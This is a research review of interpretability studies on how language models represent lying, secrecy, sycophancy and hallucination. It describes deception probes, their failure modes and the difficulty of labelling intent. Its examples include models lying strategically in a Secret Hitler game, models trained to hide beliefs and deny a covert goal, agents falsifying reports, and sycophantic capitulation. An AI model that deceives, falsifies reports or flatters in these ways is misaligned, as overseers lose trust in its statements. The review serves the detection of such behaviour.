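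This probe is the clearest example so far of a component that tracks false statements. It isn't evidence of a component that tracks intent to deceive, since the experimenters wrote the answers into the model's turn during training. The team also counts a character's false answers as lies even if the model is only role-playing, so the probe might well flag role-play. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

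### Ten features for keeping a secret

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied how deception features connect. A *transcoder* is a sparse network similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones. The team gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it that the word had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a response as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

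Lim and colleagues started from prompt words such as "hidden" and "confidential", followed the connections towards the output, and kept the 112 features that changed the model's response when steered. The ten most common, each present in 55% to 95% of 100 prompts, formed a connected cluster. Two of them, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into many more of the connections than the other eight did.

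Steering against all ten features made the model reveal the word every time it had previously withheld it. Steering against only the two central features also worked every time, while other pairs from the ten worked 46% of the time on average. Steering towards the features worked less well. Steering towards all ten made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels.

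Lim and colleagues also subtracted five times each feature's activation, an extreme intervention that turns an activation of 3 into −12, far outside the natural range. They report p < 0.001 for the central pair, but ranking first among 29 pairs gives a p-value of 1/29, or about 0.03. The smaller value must depend on further assumptions about how the effects are distributed.

The study's main limitation is that it counts keeping a secret as deception. A model that replies "I can't share that" has kept a secret, as the prompt asked, without causing anyone to believe something false. The cluster is good evidence that a few features strongly influence secrecy in this model, but it provides little evidence about lying.

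### Silent labels in a game of lies

Secrecy also appeared in a study of uninstructed lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler. An invented transcript makes the model the secret leader of one faction. In round six, the other players demand to know which side it is on. The model wins if they elect it president, so it has a strong reason to lie, and nobody enforces the rule against lying.

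All 38 models lied at least once. Trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the study is better evidence of whether models will lie in this game than of how often. In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team tuned more than 100 features with deception-related labels, and the model kept lying. The tool itself worked, since tuning a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

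The labelled features' inactivity is less surprising if they respond to text about lying, because most lies, including "I am a Liberal", are not about lying. Steering these features was not enough to control the behaviour, but other components may have compensated for the changes.

Neither result rules out an internal signal that the model is lying. To look for one, the experimenter could replay the game with the model as an ordinary Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" becomes true, and train a probe on both versions. They should then test the probe on the variants that DeLeeuw and colleagues used, such as one with teams of snails and slugs, to check that it hasn't just learned to recognise the assigned role. Replaying the game as a Liberal would also show whether the secrecy feature responds to the lie or to every player's role being secret.

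DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the feature labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, then compared SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups formed separate clusters, whether the SAE features came from that model or from an 8-billion-parameter one. However, the features that separated them best had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it. The clusters therefore show that the activations distinguish trading from refusing, but not whether they contain a signal of deception.

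### Signals that do not transfer

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give better evidence that a signal can be present even when a particular probe misses it. They trained probes on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, in which an assistant invents, omits or exaggerates facts, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows the AUROC of a simple linear probe at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for new probes, each trained on half of one test set and tested on the other half. These new probes read activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive.

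| Lie | DolusChat probe, 20% depth | DolusChat probe, 66% depth | New probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The new probes show that the activations contain something that separates lies from honest answers in every set. This may only be the difference between a denial and an admission, so the probes' scores are an upper limit on how well a linear probe could detect lying itself.

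An AUROC of 0.13 still indicates a strong signal, since reversing the probe's sign would make it 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents inventing a fact and denying hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may instead track something simpler, such as how much detail an answer gives, which could correlate with lying in one dataset and honesty in the other.

Using SAE features instead of full activations made little difference. In Gemma-2-27B, a linear probe scored 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 on the four sets with SAE features, and 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 with full activations. The type of lie in the training data mattered. Inventions, omissions and exaggerations each gave the best results on some tests, but training on all three together never did.

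### From instructed to spontaneous lies

The tests in *Beyond Liars' Bench* change the topic, the format and the reason for lying at once. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, kept the format similar and varied whether the prompt included an instruction to lie. Each system prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a fact, and the user then asked about the fact. One set of prompts included an instruction to be honest, invent something or leave something out. The other included a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and a second language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

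The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They therefore overlap, but much of each direction is separate. A probe trained on spontaneous lies classified 98% of the instructed cases correctly. A probe trained on instructed lies classified 89% of the spontaneous cases correctly, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous lies. This gap was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of lie. The probe trained on instructed lies then recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

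The asymmetry reversed for steering, where directions from instructed lies generally changed behaviour more than those from spontaneous lies, even on the spontaneous prompts. Subtracting the direction for instructed inventions turned 97% of the invented answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions. Luikham calculated the steering directions at the last prompt token, where a probe could barely distinguish the spontaneous lies from honest answers (53% accuracy). This fits Sadeghi and Becker's earlier finding that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering.

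Features found using instructed lies may therefore respond to some strategic lies and miss others. Luikham's two sets of scenarios were very similar, which probably helped the probes transfer. Features found with Long and colleagues' true-or-false task would have to transfer to a much more different setting in the Secret Agenda game, where the model isn't told to lie and composes a whole speech.

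### False alarms

Several of these studies report only AUROC, which can be high even for a probe that misses many deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that used tools under pressure. A probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

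The agent in this test was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a record of the agent's actions. The probe therefore responded to signs of falsification that another model could detect in the record, and could not have measured Gemini's own intent.

Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a well-known probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false positives. After Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. A threshold can also fail on new data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch between a detector's training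 data and the data it later checks can raise false positives to impractical levels.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test to naturally occurring lies. It used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements without being told to. Four types of probe, trained on a large and varied collection of other falsehoods, all had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The test excluded answers that the judge, another language model, had not rated as clearly true or clearly false. This makes the labels more reliable but the task easier, and the AUROC doesn't measure how often the probes would flag an honest but ambiguous answer.

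Even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare.

### Intent has no ground truth

Measuring any of these rates requires deciding which answers are lies. Cooney and colleagues tried to identify lies by training models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model assumed the user was a woman and used feminine French adjectives when translating the user's sentences, but said it didn't know the user's gender. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

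On these lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies the model had been prompted to tell. The team's own "Did you lie?" probe, which von Klinski and colleagues later tested, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the loss came from badly placed thresholds. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had used that reasoning to choose the lies.

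Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is circular. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set can label a statement as a lie only if some method can already expose it. Lies that leave no trace in the reasoning are either missing from the test set or mislabeled as honest.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: a fact stated earlier in the conversation, the model's answer after the pressure to lie is removed, or training on which the model could have done well only by learning the belief. They deliberately exclude true but misleading statements, such as the list of passed tests in the first table.

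Belief can still depend on context. The team trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers, with 2% false positives, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The team suggests that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. That is plausible, but a probe could never fail if researchers explained every miss this way, so the explanation needs support from other evidence, such as the model's normal behaviour towards free users.

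Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A false answer might be a trained reflex or part of a role, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. The Secret Agenda game has the same weakness, because a model that bluffs in a game may not be trying to deceive a real person.

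Smith and colleagues recommend testing closely related scenarios to see what the behaviour depends on. For example, an experimenter could vary how much the model gains from a lie and whether the listener already knows the truth. A model that stops lying when the listener can't be fooled gives better evidence of intent than one that lies regardless. The horizontal axis of the resulting tuning curve would still show the incentive to deceive, because the experimenter can't set intent directly.

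Wrong labels also distort the measured response. Suppose a component averages 10 on real lies and 0 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, which gives a d-prime of 10. If a fifth of the answers labelled as lies are really role-play, the average for that group falls to 8, its standard deviation rises to 4.1 and d-prime drops to 2.7. A component that responded equally to role-play and real lies would keep its d-prime of 10 and appear the better lie detector.

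## What sycophancy components respond to

A model may agree with a user out of sycophancy or because the user is right, so a component that is active whenever the model agrees is not selective for sycophancy. To find a selective component, the experimenter needs a factorial test that independently varies whether the user states a view, whether that view is right, and whether the model agrees.

The table shows the test for the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Without a stated view there is nothing to agree with, so there are six combinations instead of eight. The last four columns show the responses of four invented components.

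| User's view | Model's answer | Name | Tracks agreement | Tracks wrong answers | Adds up both | Tracks sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Genuine agreement | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sydney | Sydney | Sycophantic agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sydney | Canberra | Correct disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | Sydney | Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| None | Canberra | Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
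| None | Sydney | Ordinary error | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If the user is always wrong, the experimenter can only compare sycophantic agreement with correct disagreement, and all four components distinguish the two. Adding genuine agreement reveals the component that tracks agreement, which also responds to it. The component that adds both signals is harder to identify because it responds most to sycophantic agreement, so it would have a perfect AUROC for separating sycophantic agreement from everything else. The experimenter should therefore plot the average response in every cell and check that the five cells other than sycophantic agreement are equally low.

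The model also has to know the answer for a change to count as sycophancy, because an unsure model may have good reason to accept a suggestion. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that pushback changed 19.8% of Mistral 3.2 24B's answers to economics questions, but only 13.5% where the model had shown no uncertainty beforehand.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less honest or less independent. A response can therefore be sycophantic without containing a factual error. The cells without a stated view provide the baseline for measuring the shift.

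### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, filled in the four cells in which the user states a view. They used simple sums and eight sets of factual statements, on topics such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user stated no view. They calculated difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise at the last token of each response.

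In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of agreement fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The team then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

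| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (other: 1.0) | 8.7 (other: 0.4) | 9.3 (other: 0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (other: 1.5) | 4.1 (other: 0.2) | 3.9 (other: 0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (other: 0.6) | 7.6 (other: 2.2) | 38.8 (other: 7.9) |

These results rule out a single "agreement" signal that is merely too strong. They do not establish a component dedicated to sycophancy, because two general signals could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model represents agreement along a direction a and wrong answers along a perpendicular direction e, with relative strength s. If the four cells are equally large and each behaviour's direction is its average minus the average of the other three cells, then

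sycophantic agreement ∝ a + s·e

genuine agreement ∝ a − s·e

cosine = (1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

In early layers, where the model may not yet represent whether the answer is wrong, s is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. By the time s reaches 0.93, the cosine has fallen to 0.07.

The two signals would also explain the selective steering. Adding a + e pushes the model towards agreeing and towards wrong answers. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right. The cell averages could help distinguish between the two explanations. A dedicated sycophancy component would respond as weakly to incorrect disagreement and ordinary errors as to correct disagreement, whereas the sum of two signals would respond to the first two at about half strength.

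Steering had smaller effects on harder questions. On a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement at eight times the earlier strength reduced this by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by 0.2 points.

### When praise is sycophantic

The praise direction may track praise in general, rather than excessive praise specifically, because all the praise in its examples was excessive by design. Vennemeyer and colleagues added lavish praise to answers for a supposed mathematics professor who had asked for a simple sum.

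The same group took up the distinction in a later paper. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as

excess = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

A user deserves more praise for a better contribution, and less if we would expect more ability from them. Calling a five-year-old brilliant for adding 5 and 5 may be fine, but saying the same to a professor is flattery. A component for sycophantic praise should respond only to the flattery.

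The models' praise depended surprisingly little on how much was warranted. When the team sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into tenths by warranted praise, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest tenth to 8.12 in the highest, but average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The ratio between these ranges depends on how the team fitted its scale. Excess praise was also much more common in some subjects than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry, so a "sycophantic praise" component tested on mixed subjects could actually be responding to moral topics.

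The labels are also uncertain. Two experienced teachers judged whether praise was excessive, and their agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the researchers' labels averaged 0.45. Some of the scatter in a component's responses will therefore come from uncertainty in the labels.

### Stated opinions and bare pushback

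In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that identified safety neurons, looked for the mechanism by which a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They used multiple-choice science questions that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user named a wrong option.

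They copied activations at the last prompt token from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the one given without the opinion. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, which gives the model a legitimate reason to change its letter.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying activations into the control run had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model seems to retrieve its answer from that layer on. In the run with an opinion, copying had an effect from about layer 12. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval.

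A few early attention heads carry much of this signal. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of four of them, sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5% (the baseline is 100% because they kept only questions on which the model gave in). The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. Copying the heads' output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the output of the later answer-retrieval heads. A direction that represents "hydrogen" could therefore fail to detect the user's opinion that the answer is hydrogen.

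The team also tested invariance to format, by correlating each early head's effect in the original format with its effect in a new one.

| User's message | Correlation with original format | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Proposes a wrong option after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
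| Asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer | 0.27 | 4 |

Bare pushback therefore works largely through other heads. Several of them encode the model's original correct answer after the pushback, which suggests that they suppress it. Mistral showed a similar split, but Gemma changed its answer after bare pushback too rarely for the team to test for one. An auditor who monitors only the heads that respond to stated opinions could miss a model that abandons correct answers when someone questions them.

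The user's opinion was wrong in every prompt, so the experiment includes no cases where the model agrees with a user who is right. The team's name for the early heads, "opinion heads", is accurate because these heads may carry correct opinions just as well as wrong ones. If they do, ablating them would also make the model ignore useful corrections.

### Giving in to sources other than the user

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) identified a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources.

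Behavioural results from four frontier models support the same conclusion. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when a credible source endorsed it than when the user did. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources less often (27% against 98%), including when those were right.

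The factorial test therefore needs a fourth factor, the source of the claim. A component that responds equally to a user's guess and a textbook's statement tracks claims in the prompt, whereas one selective for sycophancy should respond more when the model defers to the user without good evidence.

### Tuning curves for social pressure

Experimenters could extend the test by varying how confident the user sounds, how much expertise they claim and how many times they push back. For each property, they should plot one curve for correct claims and another for incorrect claims. If a component's response rises equally on both curves, it tracks the pressure itself.

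Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how user confidence affects the behaviour of six models. They nudged each model towards an answer and away from it, in words ranging from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", and calculated

S = log₁₀(share giving the answer when nudged towards it / share when nudged away)

When the nudge was phrased as an instruction, Mistral Large 3's score on moral judgements rose from 0.27 at low confidence to 0.51 at medium and 0.64 at high. At high confidence, it gave the suggested judgement about 4.4 times as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away from it. Gemma's curve instead peaked at medium confidence for one kind of phrasing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from confident users' views on debate questions. These questions had no agreed right answer, so the curves can't show whether agreement was sycophantic or genuine.

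Results conflict on whether claimed expertise makes models more sycophantic. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a certified physician. Accuracy fell with each step up in rank, reaching 15% in Llama-3.1-8B when the answer was attributed to the physician. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found almost no effect, with claims of beginner or expert status changing the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of seven models.

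Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model cannot explain the conflict. Their prompts differed in whose expertise was mentioned and where. Wang and colleagues had the user claim expertise before the question, while Joswin and colleagues attributed it to another person after the answer options. Testing all four combinations would show which difference matters.

Joswin and colleagues also come closest to measuring a tuning curve for expertise inside the model. They trained a probe to predict the correct answer from activations on prompts without a hint. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the physician's hint changed the model's answer, the probe's accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers. Hints from lower-ranked sources reduced it less. The team concludes that authority erases the model's knowledge. But when a model answers correctly, the correct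 option is also the one it is about to choose, so the probe may have learned to predict the model's choice. That would explain why its accuracy fell well below the 25% expected by chance.

The experiments did not find a general "authority" direction. Adding each question's own difference between activations with and without the physician's hint changed between 63% and 82% of answers, but adding the average difference changed no more than 7%. Averaging may have cancelled out the information about which letter the hint named. Calculating a separate average for each letter would test this.

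The only measure so far for repeated pushback is behavioural. SYCON-Bench applies several rounds of pressure and records the turn at which a model first gives in. None of these studies plots a component's activity against user confidence or the number of pushbacks.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers usually calculate it by subtracting the mean activation for responses without the trait from the mean for responses with it. If the sycophantic examples mix agreement with flattery, the vector will probably point partly towards both. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this mixing to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a single trait.

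Vectors for different traits can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, despite having low cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector. A sceptical model might also doubt correct claims. The steered models made no additional errors on 16 facts, but that is too few to rule out this problem. The evidence so far suggests that persona vectors affect sycophancy, but not that they are selective for it.

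### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could be used to predict whether it was about to hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. They selected these neurons with a sparse classifier trained on trivia questions that the model had answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times. In terms of the factorial test, they compared ordinary errors with correct answers in cases where no user had stated a view.

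Multiplying the neurons' activations by up to three generally made six models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers under pressure and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the neurons as driving "over-compliance", which is much broader than sycophancy. That label may still be too narrow, because they did not test whether the neurons also make models accept correct feedback more readily.

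Later studies weaken the claim that these neurons form a general mechanism. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on such neurons in six domains, including law and finance. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 within the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in a different one.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) again predicted hallucinations from a handful of neurons, but found only small causal effects. Switching off nine of them in Gemma 3 4B reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. If the neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The selection was also partly arbitrary, since 19 of the 22 neurons chosen across three datasets were correlated more strongly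 than 0.7 with a neuron the classifier did not select.

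## Estimating how many components carry a behaviour

A classifier may need only a few neurons to predict a behaviour even when thousands carry the same signal. For example, most of the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had a near-duplicate that the classifier left out. The number of components that carry a behaviour therefore depends on whether we count those that are enough to detect it, those that are enough to produce it, or those that normally take part in it.

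### Lifetime and population sparseness

A tuning curve describes one component, so it can show lifetime sparseness (how few prompts drive that component) but not population sparseness (how few components respond to one prompt). In this invented example, one is high and the other is low.

| | Bomb request | Bread recipe | Poem | Sum | Lifetime sparseness S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
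| Component 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Component 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Component 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Population sparseness S | 0 | – | – | – | |

The last column and the bottom row use the rescaled Treves-Rolls measure S, where n is the number of prompts for lifetime sparseness and the number of components for population sparseness. Each component is as selective as it can be, yet the bomb request activates all four equally. If component 1 instead responded equally to every prompt and the others did not respond, population sparseness would be 1 for every prompt, and component 1 would have a lifetime sparseness of 0.

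Measuring population sparseness also requires a common unit for activations across neurons. A neuron with an activation of 10 and an output vector of length 0.1 adds less to the residual stream than a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector corrects for this difference in length.

Many of the components active on a request for help building a bomb are unrelated to the refusal, because the model also has to process grammar, format and topic. To count the components that carry refusal, the experimenter has to relate each one to refusal specifically, using probes, ablation or a measure of its contribution.

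### Probes with a limited number of components

In *k-sparse probing*, the experimenter picks the best k components on one set of prompts, trains a probe on only those components, and plots the probe's held-out accuracy against k. If accuracy is 95% with one component and hardly improves with 100, a single component is enough to detect the behaviour.

A curve that keeps rising shows that each component carries only part of the signal. Suppose every neuron has a d-prime of 0.5 and the noise is independent across neurons. Then k neurons together have a d-prime of 0.5√k, and accuracy rises from 60% with one neuron to 69% with 4, 84% with 16 and 98% with 64. If the 64 neurons were exact copies, noise included, the curve would be flat from the start, so a flat curve could mean either that one neuron carries the signal or that many neurons carry copies of it.

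Chen and colleagues, who identified safety neurons by comparing models before and after safety training, report one point on the curve of accuracy against number of neurons. Before the model wrote a response, a classifier using 1,500 of these neurons predicted whether the response would be harmful. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% on four test sets it had not been trained on. Without the accuracy at 15 or 150 neurons, this result doesn't show that 1,500 are needed.

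### Ablation in order

Probes count what is enough for detection, which may be far fewer components than the model uses. To count the components behind the behaviour itself, the experimenter ranks them by estimated contribution and measures two curves as k grows. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, calculate them as

faithfulness = (B_keep − B_none) / (B_full − B_none)

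completeness = (B_remove − B_none) / (B_full − B_none)

B is a continuous measure of the behaviour. B_full is its value in the intact model, and B_none is its value with every component ablated. B_keep is its value with only the top k components intact, and B_remove is its value with only the top k ablated. If the top k components produce all of the behaviour, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0 (lower completeness is better, despite the name).

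Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 5 in the intact model and by 1 with everything ablated. Keeping only the top 100 neurons gives a gap of 4.6, so faithfulness is 0.9. Ablating only those 100 gives a gap of 2.2, so completeness is 0.3. The 100 neurons nearly reproduce the behaviour alone, but the rest of the model still produces almost a third of it without them.

Redundancy is the main reason to measure both. Suppose three components each add 6 to a refusal projection, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 5.

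| Test | Result | Apparent number of components |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each component separately | The model always refuses | 0 |
| Keep one and ablate the other two | The model refuses | 1 |
| Ablate one after another | The model stops refusing after the third | 3 |

The most common test, ablating components one at a time, undercounts them the most. Measuring the projection instead of the refusal rate would help, because the projection falls from 18 to 12 when just one component is ablated. This would still miss a backup component that becomes active only after the others are ablated. Such a component contributes nothing in a normal run, so whether to count it depends on whether the experimenter wants to describe the behaviour or prevent it.

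### The effective number

Any count based on ablation needs a cutoff, such as 90% faithfulness. The *effective number* avoids this by weighting components by their contributions c:

effective number = (sum of c)² / (sum of c²)

If five components contribute 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 to a behaviour, the contributions add up to 16 and their squares add up to 86. The effective number of components is 16²/86, or about 3, so the behaviour is about as concentrated as if three components contributed equally. This equals the Treves-Rolls sparseness *a* across components multiplied by the number of components (here 5 × 0.595).

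The experimenter can set each c to the drop in behaviour after ablating that component, although redundancy would again make many of these values zero. Arora and colleagues estimate contributions without ablation. They multiply the difference in a neuron's activation between two matched inputs by the gradient, which is how much the output would change per unit of activation. For example, a difference of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6.

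Small measurement errors can greatly inflate the effective number. If the five components above come with 100,000 irrelevant neurons, each with a measured contribution of 0.001, the result rises from 3 to 156. Setting a contribution to zero if it doesn't replicate on held-out prompts reduces this error. Contributions with opposite signs partly cancel, which makes the effective number too small. For example, contributions of 8, −4 and −3 give 0.01. The experimenter should therefore calculate separate numbers for components that promote the behaviour and those that oppose it.

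The order of averaging also affects the estimate. If each of ten topics has its own refusal component, the effective number of components is 1 when the experimenter calculates it for each prompt, but 10 when they first average the contributions over all topics. Refusal seems to have both shared and category-specific features, so both figures are worth reporting.

### The dispute over neurons

A count of 200 neurons is more informative if each neuron has one clear role than if each mixes refusal with unrelated concepts. In late 2026, interpretability researchers disagreed about which case is closer to the truth.

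*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and dependent on thresholds. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one researcher might count this as one job while another counts three. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron expands to neighbouring concepts during training, not because the network packs unrelated concepts together.

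The 90% figure describes what individual neurons do, so it gives little information about how many neurons contribute to the same behaviour. If a thousand neurons each had refusal as their one main function, refusal would still be spread over a thousand neurons.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire measured something closer to population sparseness. They used a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. On each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role in the model's computations. Both results, like their tests of neuron descriptions, apply mainly to strong activations.

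The 320 neurons can be different for every token, so a whole response may use many more. The average loss over ordinary text can also hide severe damage to a rare behaviour. Suppose the average is 2 and refusals make up one token in a thousand. If the loss on those tokens rose tenfold, to 20, the overall average would rise by 0.9%.

Arora and colleagues counted the neurons involved in specific tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, roughly 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Neurons were therefore about as sparse as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Switching to neurons made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining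 gap with SAEs.

The figure of 200 counts the same neuron twice if it matters at two tokens, and it leaves out attention. Choosing between two verb forms is also much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request, so the figure is a poor guide to how many components carry refusal.

A second experiment shows that a single neuron can change an answer even when many neurons contribute to it. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues identified 257 neurons with high contributions. Yet changing the activation of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

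Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion about facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons whose individual contributions still make sense.

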